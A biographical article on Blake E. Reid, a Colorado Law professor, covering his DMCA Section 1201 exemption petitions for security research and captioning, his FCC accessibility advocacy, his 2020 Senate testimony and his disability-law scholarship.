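# Blake E. Reid: telecommunications and accessibility lawyer and Colorado Law professor

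## How did Blake Reid come to public-interest technology law?

Blake E. Reid is an American legal scholar and associate professor at the University of Colorado Law School, where he works on telecommunications, Internet, copyright and disability law. He directed the school's technology law clinic from 2013 until 2023, when, according to Colorado Law's *Getting to know Prof. Blake Reid* (2023), he moved to the research faculty.

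Reid came to law from computer science. His faculty profile, Colorado Law's *Blake E. Reid*, lists a bachelor's degree in computer science (2004) and a law degree (JD, 2010) from the University of Colorado, and a master of laws (LLM) in advocacy from Georgetown Law (2013). As a law student he was editor-in-chief of the Journal on Telecommunications and High Technology Law, now the Colorado Technology Law Journal. He later clerked for Justice Nancy E. Rice of the Colorado Supreme Court and held a post at Georgetown. Neither the profile nor Reid's own online biography gives dates for the clerkship or his start at Georgetown, but he was filing cases from Georgetown by 2011.

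Reid worked on his first public-interest case as a student in Colorado Law's Samuelson-Glushko Technology Law & Policy Clinic (TLPC). In law school clinics, students represent real clients, usually without charge, under a professor's supervision. Reid's client was J. Alex Halderman, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan who studied the security of copy-protection software.

### Section 1201 and the Halderman case

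Halderman faced a legal problem because Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 (DMCA) bans breaking digital locks on copyrighted works. Such a lock may be the encryption on a film disc, or a program that prevents a game from starting unless the disc is genuine. The ban applies even if the person who breaks the lock then does something that copyright law permits.

Fair use allows some uses of a copyrighted work without the owner's permission. Courts decide whether a use is fair by weighing its purpose and character, the nature of the work, the amount taken, and the effect on the work's market. When Congress was drafting the DMCA, the House Commerce Committee worried that a flat ban on breaking digital locks would undermine fair use. It therefore added what it called a "fail-safe mechanism", as Marybeth Peters, then Register of Copyrights and head of the U.S. Copyright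 Office, recounted in *Recommendation of the Register of Copyrights in RM 2008-8* (2010).

In the triennial review, the Register takes petitions and comments from the public, holds hearings, and consults the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department. The Register then sends a recommendation to the Librarian of Congress, who decides which classes of works to exempt for the next three years. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems* (2012) sets out what petitioners must prove. Their intended use must be noninfringing, or likely to be, and the ban must be causing it substantial harm or be more likely than not to do so within three years. Petitioners can't rely on speculation, and those who won last time must make the factual case again. A successful petition lifts the ban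 on breaking the lock, but not the separate ban on supplying tools for that purpose.

In 2003, Halderman found that holding down the shift key defeated a CD copy-protection product from SunnComm Technologies, and the company threatened to sue him, according to a University of Michigan press release, *Does anti-piracy software on video games open security risks on users' computers?* (2009). SunnComm soon withdrew the threat. Two years later, he and other researchers found that music CDs from Sony BMG installed software that opened serious security holes. The software included a "rootkit", code that hides itself and can hide other programs. Halderman and Edward Felten of Princeton then won an exemption in 2006 for security research on copy-protected CDs.

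By 2008 the danger had moved to video games, which the CD exemption did not cover. On 2 December Reid filed a new request, signing it with Halderman and his three supervising professors, Paul Ohm, Harry Surden and J. Brad Bernthal. Halderman (2008), in *Comment of J. Alex Halderman*, asked for one of two exemptions. The broad version covered literary works (which in copyright law include computer programs), sound recordings and audiovisual works on personal computers, where the lock creates or exploits a security flaw and the researcher breaks it solely to test, investigate or correct that flaw in good faith. The fallback had the same conditions but covered only PC video games. Both closely followed the wording the Librarian had approved in 2006.

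The best evidence concerned SafeDisc, Macrovision's copy-protection system, which came preinstalled on nearly every copy of Windows XP and Windows 2003. SafeDisc ran as a device driver, a program with almost unrestricted access to the machine. A flaw in it let an attacker who already had some access to the computer take complete control, whereas the Sony rootkit only let attackers hide their files and programs. A security researcher noticed the flaw in 2007, after more than six years, and only because malicious software was already exploiting it. Reid and his colleagues estimated that nearly one billion PCs were exposed, two thousand times the rootkit's half million. That figure came from a forecast of all Windows installations, so it is best treated as an upper limit. Elsewhere in the same filing, they gave the number as hundreds of millions.

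No independent expert had rigorously studied SecuROM, a Sony product that dozens of game publishers used. Some users complained that it disabled firewalls and antivirus software, and buyers of games such as *Spore* and *Mass Effect* had brought three class actions. Sony maintained that SecuROM was safe. Halderman did not allege a specific flaw. He argued that the uncertainty itself did harm, and that one proper study could probably end it if researchers did not have to fear a lawsuit.

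The filing argued that the research was fair use because security researchers examine the digital lock and make little or no use of the game it protects. It also argued that any sales lost to a damning report would be like those lost to a bad review, which copyright law does not count as harm. Techdirt's *Security Researchers Shouldn't Face DMCA Liability While Protecting Users From Faulty DRM* (2009) noted that prominent security researchers endorsed the request. Halderman, Reid and colleagues also sent it to the Federal Trade Commission for a public meeting on digital locks in March 2009.

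A coalition of copyright owners opposed both versions. It argued that there was little documented evidence of security flaws in game locks, and none that the law had deterred anyone. It said that researchers at the security company Symantec had found the SafeDisc problem, Microsoft had issued a patch, and nobody had threatened to sue. The coalition added that Section 1201 already had a permanent exception for security testing, subsection (j), which might apply.

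Peters sent her recommendation to the Librarian on 11 June 2010. She rejected the broad class for lack of evidence. Halderman had offered only predictions about e-books and streaming video, and Peters thought one source in the filing, on Adobe's streaming technology, tended to refute the claim it was cited to support. NTIA had urged her to grant the broad class anyway, arguing that new flaws were certain to appear in other kinds of lock. Peters answered that the review dealt with proven or likely harm to particular classes of works, and that wider policy arguments should go to Congress. By the same reasoning, she let the 2006 exemption for CDs lapse because nobody had submitted new evidence about CDs.

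Peters kept video games in the exemption because of SafeDisc. She wrote that the material on SecuROM "simply proves that suspicion exists", and it would not have been enough by itself, but SafeDisc had a verified flaw that was present on a very large number of machines. She responded to the claim that the system had worked by saying that the flaw had gone undiscovered for six years and that attackers had found it first. She also accepted the fair use argument. She thought it unclear whether the exception in subsection (j) covered locks on copyrighted works at all, because Congress seemed to have had firewalls and antivirus software in mind.

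Reid and his colleagues had limited the exemption in the clinic's draft to locks that "create or exploit" security flaws. Read literally, that phrase would have required a researcher to know of a flaw before looking for it, and would have excluded anyone who found the lock to be safe. Peters improved the draft by removing the phrase. She also added two conditions modelled on subsection (j). Researchers had to use what they learned primarily to promote computer security, and had to handle it in a way that did not facilitate infringement or other unlawful acts. The Librarian adopted the video game class in the final rule, which NTIA (2012) dates to 27 July 2010.

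Reid has since named this case as the reason he went into public service. In a short interview, Colorado Law's *Blake Reid*, he said it had shown him that "many critical voices are missing from or underrepresented in policy discussions" and that he could help include them. He was speaking years later, to students considering similar work, but his next job supports his account.

### Georgetown and the captioning exemption

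The job was at the Institute for Public Representation (IPR), a public-interest law clinic at Georgetown Law, where Reid was a graduate fellow and staff attorney in First Amendment and media law. He supervised students there, as Ohm, Surden and Bernthal had supervised him. His clients included Telecommunications for the Deaf and Hard of Hearing, Inc. (TDI), a non-profit that campaigns for equal access to media.

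Much of TDI's work concerned closed captions, the text of a video's speech and sounds that a viewer can switch on. Captions identify speakers and audible noises, which subtitles often leave out, and let viewers adjust the size and colour of the text, which subtitles do not. The counterpart for blind viewers is video description, a spoken account of what is happening on screen.

The Twenty-First Century Communications and Video Accessibility Act (CVAA), which President Obama signed on 8 October 2010, extended captioning duties to the Internet. It directed the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US communications regulator, to write captioning rules for online video and the devices that play it. The duty to caption applied only to programmes that had already appeared on television with captions. It did not cover DVDs, Blu-ray discs or series made for streaming services.

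In 2011 Reid and his students petitioned the Copyright Office on behalf of TDI. Gallaudet University, whose Technology Access Program works on accessible communications, and the Participatory Culture Foundation joined the petition. It asked for four exemptions from Section 1201, covering captions and video description for online video and discs. These would have let developers break digital locks to overlay new captions on a film or to extract and correct existing ones. As an alternative, the petitioners proposed a single general exemption for accessibility work on several classes of works.

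Film, music, software and publishing associations objected, as did the two bodies that license the copy protection on DVDs and Blu-ray discs. Reid answered them in TDI's *Reply Comments of Telecommunications for the Deaf and Hard of Hearing, Inc* (2012), which he filed on 2 March 2012 with a student, Raffi Melanson. The opponents argued that the CVAA and market pressure were already making video accessible. Reid replied that although Netflix had announced that content with captions or subtitles made up more than 80 per cent of the hours its US customers streamed, subscribers could turn them on for fewer than 5,000 of nearly 12,000 titles. He added that only 175 of the tens of thousands of films released since 2000 had video description.

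The associations also called errors in existing captions a "mere inconvenience". Reid used an example from the National Association of the Deaf, in which one wrong letter in a caption could lead a deaf viewer to believe that the United States was going to war with Iran when the newsreader had said Iraq. He rejected the suggestion that writing captions might infringe copyright, arguing that captioning for accessibility was a model case of fair use. He added that a petitioner only had to show that a use was likely to be fair, and did not need a court ruling exactly on point.

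Licensing took longer to settle. At a hearing on 5 June 2012, the representative of the Blu-ray licensing body suggested that it might give developers a free licence, which would make an exemption for discs unnecessary. The two sides met twice that summer but failed to agree. In a letter reporting this, the Institute for Public Representation (2012) relied on the definition in Section 1201, under which circumvention means decrypting a work "without the authority of the copyright owner". The licensing bodies had conceded that they could not give permission on behalf of any film's owner, so a developer with their licence would still lack the authority that Section 1201 requires.

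The Librarian's final rule of 26 October 2012 included a narrow captioning exemption. IP-Watch's *US Makes New Exemptions to Digital Millennium Copyright Act Provision* (2012) reported that it let people break a lock only to access the playhead and time code information, the data that show which moment of the video is playing, and only for research and development of players. That access is enough to keep a separate caption file in sync with a film. On its face, the exemption does not let anyone extract and repair faulty captions, which was a large part of what TDI had wanted.

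Reid took the complaint to the general public in March 2013 in an article for the online magazine Slate, "The Digital Millennium Copyright Act Is Even Worse Than You Think". Public Citizen's *A Disability-Rights Critique of the Digital Millenium Copyright Act* excerpted it at length. Reid points out that making a work accessible usually means converting it from one medium to another, such as speech to text. Copyright law arguably allows this without the owner's consent, but digital locks prevent it in practice. Bypassing the locks is often technically trivial, but the DMCA makes it illegal whatever the purpose. Disability groups must then spend months on a petition, against well-funded opponents, for relief that expires after three years.

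In a passage reprinted in Boing Boing's *How the Digital Millennium Copyright Act punishes people with disabilities*, Reid wrote that the exemption in his own case was "so riddled with caveats" that it was hard to tell what research, if any, it was meant to enable. The general accessibility exemption had fared worse. According to Reid, the Copyright Office did not even invite comment on it, though the copyright associations had argued against it anyway.

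The playhead clause supports his view of the captioning exemption, but the record on the review as a whole is more mixed. In the same 2012 rule, the Librarian widened an exemption that lets blind readers use screen readers on locked e-books, over the objections of the same associations and with support from Reid's old clinic in Colorado. But that exemption's history also supports his point about having to ask again every three years. Peters had recommended against renewing it in 2010, and it survived only because the Librarian granted it anyway.

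### Video clips at the FCC

TDI was pressing the FCC over the same gaps. On 27 April 2012, it and other consumer groups petitioned the agency to reconsider the online captioning rules adopted that January. They asked the FCC to extend the rules to video clips, meaning excerpts from full-length programmes, and to consider requiring device makers to keep captions in time with the picture. Clips mattered because so much news reached people online in that form. Reid was TDI's counsel at the Copyright Office that spring, so he probably worked on the petition, but the replies to it refer only to the groups.

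TDI argued that the CVAA unambiguously required captions on clips and that the FCC had no power to exclude them. The broadcasters' trade association, NAB, replied in its *Opposition to Petition for Reconsideration* (2012) that committee reports in both houses of Congress had said the opposite. NAB also quoted TDI's own statement to the FCC in November 2011 that Congress meant "full-length programming" to exclude clips and outtakes. At that time, TDI had asked only for a careful definition of those terms. Whatever the merits of captioning clips, this earlier position made TDI's legal argument look like an afterthought.

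In its June 2013 *Closed Captioning of Internet Protocol-Delivered Video Programming* (2013), the FCC put off deciding the request on clips and told its Media Bureau to call for up-to-date information within six months. It also opened a further round of comment on the timing of captions. Reid completed his Georgetown degree that year and returned to Colorado to direct the clinic where he had represented Halderman.

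## What did he do as director of Colorado's technology law clinic?

Reid directed the TLPC for ten years. Under him, the clinic represented security researchers and disability organisations at the Copyright Office and TDI at the FCC, the kinds of cases he had worked on as a student and at Georgetown. Intellectual Property Watch (2017) listed him as an assistant clinical professor. By 2020 he was a full clinical professor and faculty director of the Silicon Flatirons Center, the university's technology policy centre.

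Reid supervised students who represented the clinic's clients. One client was Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University who wanted a wider exemption for security research. Green's *Long-Form Comment*, filed in early 2015, lists Chelsea Brooks and Joseph de Raismes as student attorneys, Andy Sayler as student technologist, and Reid as director.

### Security research in 2015 and 2018

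Earlier exemptions had covered copy-protected CDs and then PC video games. Green asked for one that covered all software, so that researchers could find, fix, disclose and teach about security flaws. The clinic also wanted to close a gap in the Copyright Office's draft, which applied only to software and other literary works. A lock on a device may also protect pictures, video or sound, so a researcher who bypassed it to reach the software might still have broken the law.

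Much of the filing explains what the locks are and how researchers get past them. Some programs check a password against stored values. Others contact the maker's server for approval, which fails if the maker has shut the server down or if the research is done in a secure laboratory without Internet access. A researcher can alter the program so that it skips the check, or run a local server that imitates the maker's. Another lock, obfuscation, rewrites a program so that a computer can still run it but a person can hardly read it. A researcher has to reverse the process before looking for flaws.

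Carmakers, medical device companies and software trade groups opposed the security exemptions. They argued that Section 1201's permanent exceptions were enough and that manufacturers often authorised independent research, according to the final rule in the Federal Register (2015). They feared that criminals would use published findings to attack cars and medical devices, and wanted researchers to tell the manufacturer before publishing. The Department of Transportation, the Environmental Protection Agency and the Food and Drug Administration also had reservations, mostly about safety. NTIA supported an exemption for all software.

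The Register agreed that the research was probably fair use and that the permanent exceptions did not accommodate it. But she refused to cover all software, because the evidence mostly concerned consumer products and the request would have included software for nuclear power plants and air traffic control. The exemption the Librarian adopted covered consumer devices, voting machines, motor vehicles, and medical implants that no patient was using or would use. Researchers had to work in a "controlled environment", break no other law, and use their findings primarily to promote safety or security. For everything except voting machines, they also had to wait 12 months, a third of the exemption's term, so that other agencies could prepare.

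In the next review the clinic represented Halderman and Edward Felten, working with the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group. The Copyright Office had by then introduced a short procedure for renewing exemptions unchanged, and nobody had to argue the 2015 exemption again from the beginning. Widening it still required the full process. The clinic's own account, TLPC's *Section 1201 Security Research Exemption*, describes three objections to the 2015 terms:

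- The list of permitted devices excluded systems such as building automation, aircraft electronics and traffic controls.
- The phrase "controlled environment" suggested a laboratory, although some research has to take place in the field.
- The ban on violating "any applicable law" exposed researchers to DMCA liability for breaching federal or state rules they might not know about.

The clinic's account also lists voting machines among the excluded systems. That is a mistake, since the 2015 exemption named them expressly.

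Opponents answered that the conditions were reasonable and that removing them would endanger public safety and national security. *Are Reforms to Section 1201 Needed and Warranted?*, Reid's testimony to the Senate (Reid, 2020), quotes a comment from voting machine vendors that the change would give "anonymous hackers a license to attack critical infrastructure". But the Justice Department's computer crime section, which prosecutes hackers, supported dropping the consumer-device limit and did not object to removing the "controlled environment" condition. It was also willing to give up the words "any applicable law", provided that the exemption still mentioned the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking statute.

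Karyn Temple, then Acting Register, recommended removing the device limit and the word "controlled". For installations that a researcher can't acquire, such as a building's control system, she required the permission of the owner or operator. An independent researcher still could not test a city's traffic signals without the city's permission. According to the final rule in the Federal Register (2018), Temple kept the remaining conditions because the applicants had not shown that they impeded legitimate research. The Librarian adopted her version on 26 October 2018.

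### Captions for classroom video

In the same review Reid represented the Association of Transcribers and Speech-to-Text Providers, whose request resembled part of TDI's from 2011. The association wanted disability services staff at schools and universities to be allowed to bypass the copy protection on DVDs, Blu-ray discs and online video to add captions and video description. Federal disability laws require nearly all such institutions to accommodate disabled students. But many films had no captions or description, and copyright owners often neither added them nor gave permission when a school asked.

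A coalition of copyright owners that included the film studios' association opposed the exemption. It argued that many discs already came with captions, and that a captioned or described film was probably a "derivative work", a new version that only the copyright owner may authorise. Reid answered that this accessibility work was fair use, citing a 2014 federal appeals court decision on digitised library books. He also objected to the coalition's conduct. It had accused his clients of failing to explain their plans, although they had submitted an 8,000-word description, and it had skipped the public hearing, then argued its case to the Copyright Office in a private meeting. The Office permitted such meetings in 2018 if participants filed a summary for the record, and it let Reid's side reply.

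The Librarian granted the exemption, with NTIA's support. It covered for-profit and nonprofit schools, colleges and universities, and it let them alter the film itself, whereas the 2012 captioning exemption had only let developers read timing data. There were three main conditions. The accessible version had to be a necessary accommodation for a student under disability law. The institution first had to make a reasonable effort to obtain an accessible copy at a fair price and in good time. It also had to store and distribute its own version in a way that prevented further copying. Temple intended the search requirement to encourage studios to sell more accessible versions. However, the exemption's text did not clearly allow a university to caption its film collection before a student needed it.

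### Captioning at the FCC

Reid told Colorado Law in the interview that he had worked for TDI on "just about every facet of the law and policy surrounding closed captioning", before the FCC, the Copyright Office and the federal appeals courts. Many of his students worked on related projects.

The FCC made two decisions on TDI's requests in his first year as director. In February 2014 it adopted its first quality standards for television captions, which had to be accurate, complete, in time with the sound and placed so that they did not cover other important parts of the picture. TDI had asked for such standards in 2004, long before Reid represented it, so most of the credit belongs to the organisation's persistence. In July the FCC decided a question it had put off in 2013, requiring captions on online video clips from programmes that had appeared on television with captions. The requirement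 began in January 2016 with single excerpts and extended in 2017 to montages and to clips of live programmes. Broadcasters had opposed any such duty, and they won some limits. The rule applied only to clips on a broadcaster's or distributor's own website or app, and clips of live programmes could go up without captions for the first 12 hours.

In July 2019 the clinic petitioned the FCC on behalf of TDI and other groups to set measurable standards for the quality of captions on live television, where they are hardest to get right. The groups also wanted guidance on automatic speech recognition, which some stations had begun to use in place of human captioners. The FCC asked for public comments that August.

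### The Senate hearing of 2020

On 16 September 2020 Reid testified before the Senate subcommittee on intellectual property, which was considering whether to reform Section 1201. By then he had taken part in five triennial reviews, and much of his testimony was about the burden they put on people who need exemptions.

Reid estimated that the legal work for one exemption takes more than 500 hours, citing the Copyright Office's 2017 study of Section 1201. Using a standard table of lawyers' rates, he put the cost at more than $100,000 if law clerks did the work at $206 an hour, and more than $375,000 if a lawyer with 11 to 19 years' experience did it at $759 an hour. Clinics do this work free, but applicants without one would have to pay these amounts, and Reid thought that some people never applied because the few clinics had no room for them. The estimate applies to new or wider exemptions,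 since the form for a simple renewal is now only a couple of pages long.

His example of waste was the exemption that lets blind people use screen readers on locked e-books. The American Foundation for the Blind first asked for it in the 2003 review, and it and other groups had since asked six more times. In 2017 Temple herself could not identify "a substantive value" in making them ask again. Reid added that he could not recall any opponent in two decades producing evidence that anyone had abused a renewed or expanded exemption.

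His main proposal was for Congress to outlaw breaking a digital lock only when it is connected to copyright infringement, a condition called a nexus requirement. This would have made most exemptions unnecessary. He took the idea from *Chamberlain v. Skylink*, a 2004 decision in which the Federal Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused to let a maker of garage door openers use the DMCA against a rival's remote control. A bill introduced in 2015 would have written the same rule into the statute. Reid also argued that many of the activities in question are forms of speech, and that a law requiring people to seek government permission before speaking is a "prior restraint", which the First Amendment rarely allows.

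If Congress would not go that far, Reid wanted it to repair the triennial review. Long-standing exemptions would become permanent, and the others would no longer expire automatically. People could apply at any time and get a quick decision. He cited the sudden move to remote teaching during the COVID-19 pandemic as a need that could not wait for the next review. A single exemption could cover every kind of work, and it would protect people who supply tools or help as well as those who use them.

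He also wanted to lower applicants' burden of proof and end the rule that "mere inconvenience" does not count as harm. Under his proposals, the Copyright Office would leave unsettled questions of infringement to the courts and could not refuse an exemption for reasons unrelated to copyright, such as vehicle emissions. It would also have to look for needed exemptions itself and follow the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make rules.

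### The case against an infringement requirement

J. Matthew Williams, a lawyer who had represented the copyright owners in the 2018 captioning dispute, testified for the film, music and video game associations and opposed any change to the law. Williams (2020), in *Are Reforms to Section 1201 Needed and Warranted?*, argued that the right to control access has to be separate from infringement. Someone who gets into a streaming service without a password and watches a film may not infringe any of a copyright owner's ordinary rights. If Section 1201 applied only to infringement, it would add almost nothing to existing infringement law. Williams credited the section with making streaming and digital rentals possible, and noted that the three industries had earned nearly $90 billion in the United States in 2019. The industries prospered under Section 1201, but the revenue figure doesn't show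 how much of their success was due to it.

In a 2017 study, the Copyright Office had similarly concluded that the "overall structure and scope" of Section 1201 was sound. Regan Smith, the office's general counsel, told the senators that Congress had meant to create an independent right, in line with the treaties the DMCA implemented, according to *Senate DMCA Hearing Explores the Current State of Section 1201*, an account by the Copyright Alliance, a copyright owners' group.

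Reid (2020) replied to Williams's examples one by one in *Responses to Questions for the Record*, his written answers of 7 October. He wrote that hackers routinely broke into streaming accounts, yet the associations cited no case of anyone using Section 1201 to stop them. Keeping a rented film would normally breach the customer's contract, and playing a pirated game already involved infringement. He did find one streaming company, Netflix, that had cited Section 1201, when defending a lawsuit over its missing captions.

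Another witness, Seth Greenstein, had listed ten cases as proof that Section 1201 worked. Reid objected that most of them also included infringement claims. He was right that lawsuits resting on Section 1201 alone are rare, but by his own count four of the ten included no infringement claim, and a nexus requirement would put those cases at risk. One of the other six, *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), also helps Williams. It concerned software that played *World of Warcraft* automatically, and the game's owner lost on infringement but won under Section 1201.

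Both men also interpreted the shortage of cases in ways that suited their arguments. Reid took it as a sign that copyright owners did not need the access right. Williams (2020), in *Responses to Questions Concerning the Senate Judiciary Committee Subcommittee on Intellectual Property*, noted that there had been virtually no litigation over research and other activities covered by the permanent exceptions, and concluded that nobody could call those exceptions too narrow. Neither inference is safe, because a law that deters people also produces few lawsuits. The law may have kept pirates away from locked works and led researchers to drop projects.

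Reid and Williams also disagreed about the triennial review. Williams found it fair, cordial and not unduly burdensome, and said applicants could find lawyers at firms, charities and clinics. Reid, who ran one of those clinics, had told the senators there were too few clinics.

The Copyright Office agreed with Reid more on particular reforms than on the structure of the law. According to Velander's *Senate IP Subcommittee Hearing Addresses Section 1201 Reform*, Smith recommended giving the Office power to let people get help from others in using an exemption, broadening the permanent exceptions for security testing and encryption research, and adding permanent exemptions for assistive technology, repair and phone unlocking. Smith also recommended a presumption that existing exemptions would continue. Reid welcomed some of this but thought the assistive technology proposal was too narrow,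 since it was based on the e-book exemption and did not cover every kind of work or disability.

Senator Richard Blumenthal asked whether research on voting machines needed a permanent exemption, and Reid said one was critical. The Copyright Alliance objected that Section 1201 already had one, in its exception for law enforcement, intelligence and other government activities. That exception covers work by or for the government, so it would not have protected independent academics such as Halderman and Felten, whom the clinic represented.

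### Section 1201 since the hearing

Congress had still not adopted a nexus requirement by August 2024, when the federal appeals court in Washington ruled on a constitutional challenge to Section 1201. Matthew Green, the clinic's client in 2015, was one of the plaintiffs. A district judge had let part of the case proceed in 2019, which Reid mentioned to the senators. But in *Green v. Department of Justice*, the appeals court rejected the argument that the ban on breaking locks, with its system of exemptions, violates the First Amendment on its face. The decision seriously weakens Reid's claim that the triennial review is a prior restraint, although individuals can still challenge the law over particular uses.

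The district judge in Green's case had also held that the Administrative Procedure Act did not apply to the triennial review, and Reid had told the Senate that this was wrong. In June 2024 the same appeals court reached the same conclusion as Reid, holding in a case brought by medical equipment makers that the Act does apply. People who object to the grant or refusal of an exemption can therefore challenge the decision in court under the Act.

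The 2021 review removed two of the restrictions described above. Security researchers no longer lose the exemption by breaking another law, though they remain liable under that law. Schools and universities can now caption and describe videos for staff as well as students, and can do so ahead of time if they reasonably expect to use the video for a specific activity. The Librarian renewed both exemptions in 2024. The clinic's clients won these changes through the process that Reid had asked Congress to replace.

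### The study for WIPO

Reid also worked on the same problem internationally. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, oversees the Marrakesh Treaty of 2013, which requires countries to permit accessible copies of books for people who are blind or otherwise unable to read print. The treaty leaves out deaf people and many others. WIPO's copyright committee commissioned a study of other disabilities because the treaty had not included them, according to *SCCR 34 Discussions on Limitations and Exceptions for people with other disabilities* by KEI, a campaign group that follows WIPO. Reid presented the plan for the study in 2017 with two students, Gabriel Daily and Nick Ewing, and with Caroline Ncube, a law professor at the University of Cape Town.

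Reid and Ncube presented a first version that November and a revised one on 3 April 2019. The first relied on questionnaires that WIPO's member states had filled in. For the revision, they also examined the countries' copyright laws, so the results no longer depended only on which governments had replied. According to a University of Cape Town overview (2019), they used a definition of disability based on human rights, with several broad categories.

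Reid and Ncube (2019), in *Scoping Study on Access to Copyright Protected Works by Persons With Disabilities*, found that more than half of WIPO's member states had some copyright exception for disability. A third of those states had exceptions that covered all disabilities. These figures reflect only what the statutes permit, so a country with a broad exception may still have few captioned films or accessible books. Ncube, Reid and Oriakhogba (2020), in *Beyond the Marrakesh VIP Treaty*, used the same evidence to classify the exceptions and discuss the technologies that people with various disabilities rely on.

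## What does his scholarship say about disability and technology?

The copyright exceptions that Reid and Ncube counted for WIPO allow people to make accessible copies of a work but don't require anyone to do so. In much of his academic writing on disability, Reid asks who should have that duty.

### Websites as places

The Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 (ADA) is the best-known US law against disability discrimination. Its Title III covers private businesses. It bans discrimination in any "place of public accommodation" and gives examples such as hotels, theatres and shops. The first website appeared five months after the Act became law, so judges have had to decide whether a website can be such a place. Reid (2020), in *Internet Architecture and Disability*, sorted their answers by circuit, the regions into which the federal appeals courts are divided:

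- Courts in the First, Second and Seventh Circuits accept that a website can be a place in its own right, even if the business has no premises.
- Courts in the Ninth and Eleventh Circuits require a connection, or "nexus", between the website and a physical place. On this test customers could sue Target and Domino's Pizza over their websites, but not eBay.
- Courts in the Third Circuit exclude websites altogether. A federal court in Pennsylvania rejected a claim over Macy's website although Macy's has shops.

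The same company could therefore win in one state and lose in another. In 2012 a federal court in Massachusetts held that Title III could apply to Netflix, but a federal court in California held that it did not, because Netflix's website was not a physical place. Netflix settled the Massachusetts case by agreeing to caption everything it streamed. Many other businesses have also settled, which is one reason the question stayed open.

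Reid explains the split using a distinction drawn by the legal scholar Orin Kerr. From an internal perspective, a user "visits" a website as a shopper visits a store. From an external perspective, the Internet is a set of computers exchanging data. Courts that accept websites as places take the internal view. Reid thinks disability advocates were right to argue for that view, because it wins cases and keeps attention on what disabled people experience.

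Reid complains that the place metaphor has narrowed the subject of Internet accessibility to websites, and mostly to whether they work with screen readers, the software that reads text aloud to blind users. The metaphor fits poorly with phone apps, video games, household devices and the Internet connection itself. Bradley Areheart and Michael Stein, who had made a broad civil rights case for applying the ADA online, defined Internet accessibility mainly as the ability to use websites. They argued that an Internet subscription would be relatively meaningless without accessible websites. Reid shares their goal but thinks their definition leaves out too much.

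Eric Goldman, another Internet law scholar, objected in 2012 to applying the ADA online, warning that it could undermine Internet law and make lawyers rich. Reid responds only to the worry about cost, pointing out that Title III already excuses businesses from changes that would be an undue burden.

### Who has to act

Internet engineers describe the network in layers, each relying on the one below. Reid uses a simple version with four layers: content (a single article or video), applications (the web, email, streaming), the network protocols that carry data, and the physical cables and radio links. He adds the devices people hold or wear. Lawrence Solum and Minn Chung had argued that regulation should target the layer where a problem arises, which for accessibility can mean a different defendant.

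If a screen reader can't read the menu on a restaurant's website, the restaurant is responsible under Title III. But the restaurant may well have built the site with a service such as WordPress or Squarespace, whose templates generate the code. Reid cites a survey in which nearly 55 per cent of the ten million most popular websites used such systems. If a template causes the problem, the restaurant may not know how to fix it, while the hosting company could fix it for every customer at once. In 2018 WordPress's accessibility lead resigned in protest over the state of its new editor. Reid found no significant lawsuit against a hosting platform.

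Another body, the World Wide Web Consortium, decides what "accessible" means. It sets technical standards for the web and publishes voluntary accessibility guidelines that courts and settlements often refer to. Title III does not apply to the consortium, and judges have shown little ability to improve on its work. Peter Blanck, a disability law scholar, had criticised reliance on the guidelines because they serve people with sensory disabilities better than people with cognitive ones. The Justice Department began writing its own website rules in 2010 but withdrew the project in 2017.

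Social media and video platforms are a harder case. If the law acts at the layer where the problem arises, the person who uploads a video should caption it. But YouTube users were uploading more than 400 hours of video a minute, and many were ordinary people for whom paying a captioner might well be an undue burden. Reid acknowledged this and added that platforms might claim immunity under Section 230 if the duty fell on them instead. He thought automatic captioning might be the way to handle the volume, but warned that its quality was still a significant problem.

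The duty to caption has been hard to assign even among professional companies. In 1997 the FCC made television distributors responsible for captions, expecting them to require captions from programme makers by contract. In 2016 it moved part of the duty to the programme makers because the contracts had not worked.

Reid's most concrete suggestion is to fund accessibility for online content in a similar way to telephone relay services, which can put an interpreter or typist on the line when a deaf person calls a hearing person. Title IV of the ADA spreads the cost of relay services across all telephone customers, and the FCC runs the scheme. Reid is unsure a similar scheme would work for platforms that charge users nothing and make their money from advertising. He does not offer a full set of solutions, and says the problems are too large for one article.

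The lower layers raise questions that Title III hardly addresses. Net neutrality is the principle that Internet providers should not discriminate between services. In 2014 Verizon's lobbyists told members of Congress that it would hurt disabled people, who they said needed special fast lanes. Reid represented TDI and other groups that disagreed. They told the FCC that accessible services worked on an open network and that providers had blocked video-calling apps that sign language users relied on. The FCC banned such blocking in 2015 and lifted the ban in 2017. Reid discloses that he was an advocate in this dispute, so his account is not neutral.

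The law also has gaps in how it covers devices. A speaker that works only by voice is of little use to someone who can't hear or speak. The Justice Department has said the ADA does not apply directly to the manufacture of products. FCC rules cover telephones and video players, among other things, but the agency has exempted e-book readers and the entertainment systems in some cars.

Reid concludes that telecommunications law deserves the same standing as the ADA in disability law. He wants both of the main policy options, a general civil rights statute that courts apply case by case and detailed technical rules that an agency writes for particular industries. He later cited "Two Paths for Digital Disability Law", his 2022 article in the magazine *Communications of the ACM*, to support the view that telecommunications law has been fundamental to making Internet technology accessible.

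### The "ableist tradition" in copyright

Copyright law affects accessibility by requiring the owner's permission. In *Copyright and Disability*, Reid (2021) argues that US copyright policy has an "ableist tradition" of ranking disabled people's interests below those of others. In his view, it puts the copyright owner's hypothetical interest in refusing permission ahead of a disabled reader's actual interest in reading. He builds on Eric Johnson, who wrote in 2010 that American intellectual property law had developed "in ignorance of disabilities". Reid also argues that copyright has intruded on disability policy, where it was largely unnecessary.

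His first history concerns books, and for most of that history copyright was not the main obstacle to making them accessible. An Italian Jesuit, Francesco Lana de Terzi, proposed an alphabet of raised dashes in 1670, more than 150 years before Louis Braille published his system of dots, but nothing came of it. Rival alphabets later competed in American schools into the twentieth century. Embossed books were also expensive, so governments paid for them. Kentucky founded the American Printing House for the Blind in 1858, and Congress gave it a $250,000 endowment in 1879. In 1931 Congress gave the Library of Congress $100,000 to supply books to blind adults. These laws did not require publishers to make accessible books, and third parties made them instead.

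The Library routinely asked copyright owners for permission first. At congressional hearings in 1975, Irwin Karp, counsel to the Authors League, presented authors' consent as generous and insisted that they keep the right to refuse. Margaret Rockwell of Washington Ear, a non-profit that made works accessible, complained that permission often took years. Congress responded in the Copyright Act of 1976 with a standard form on which owners could volunteer their consent.

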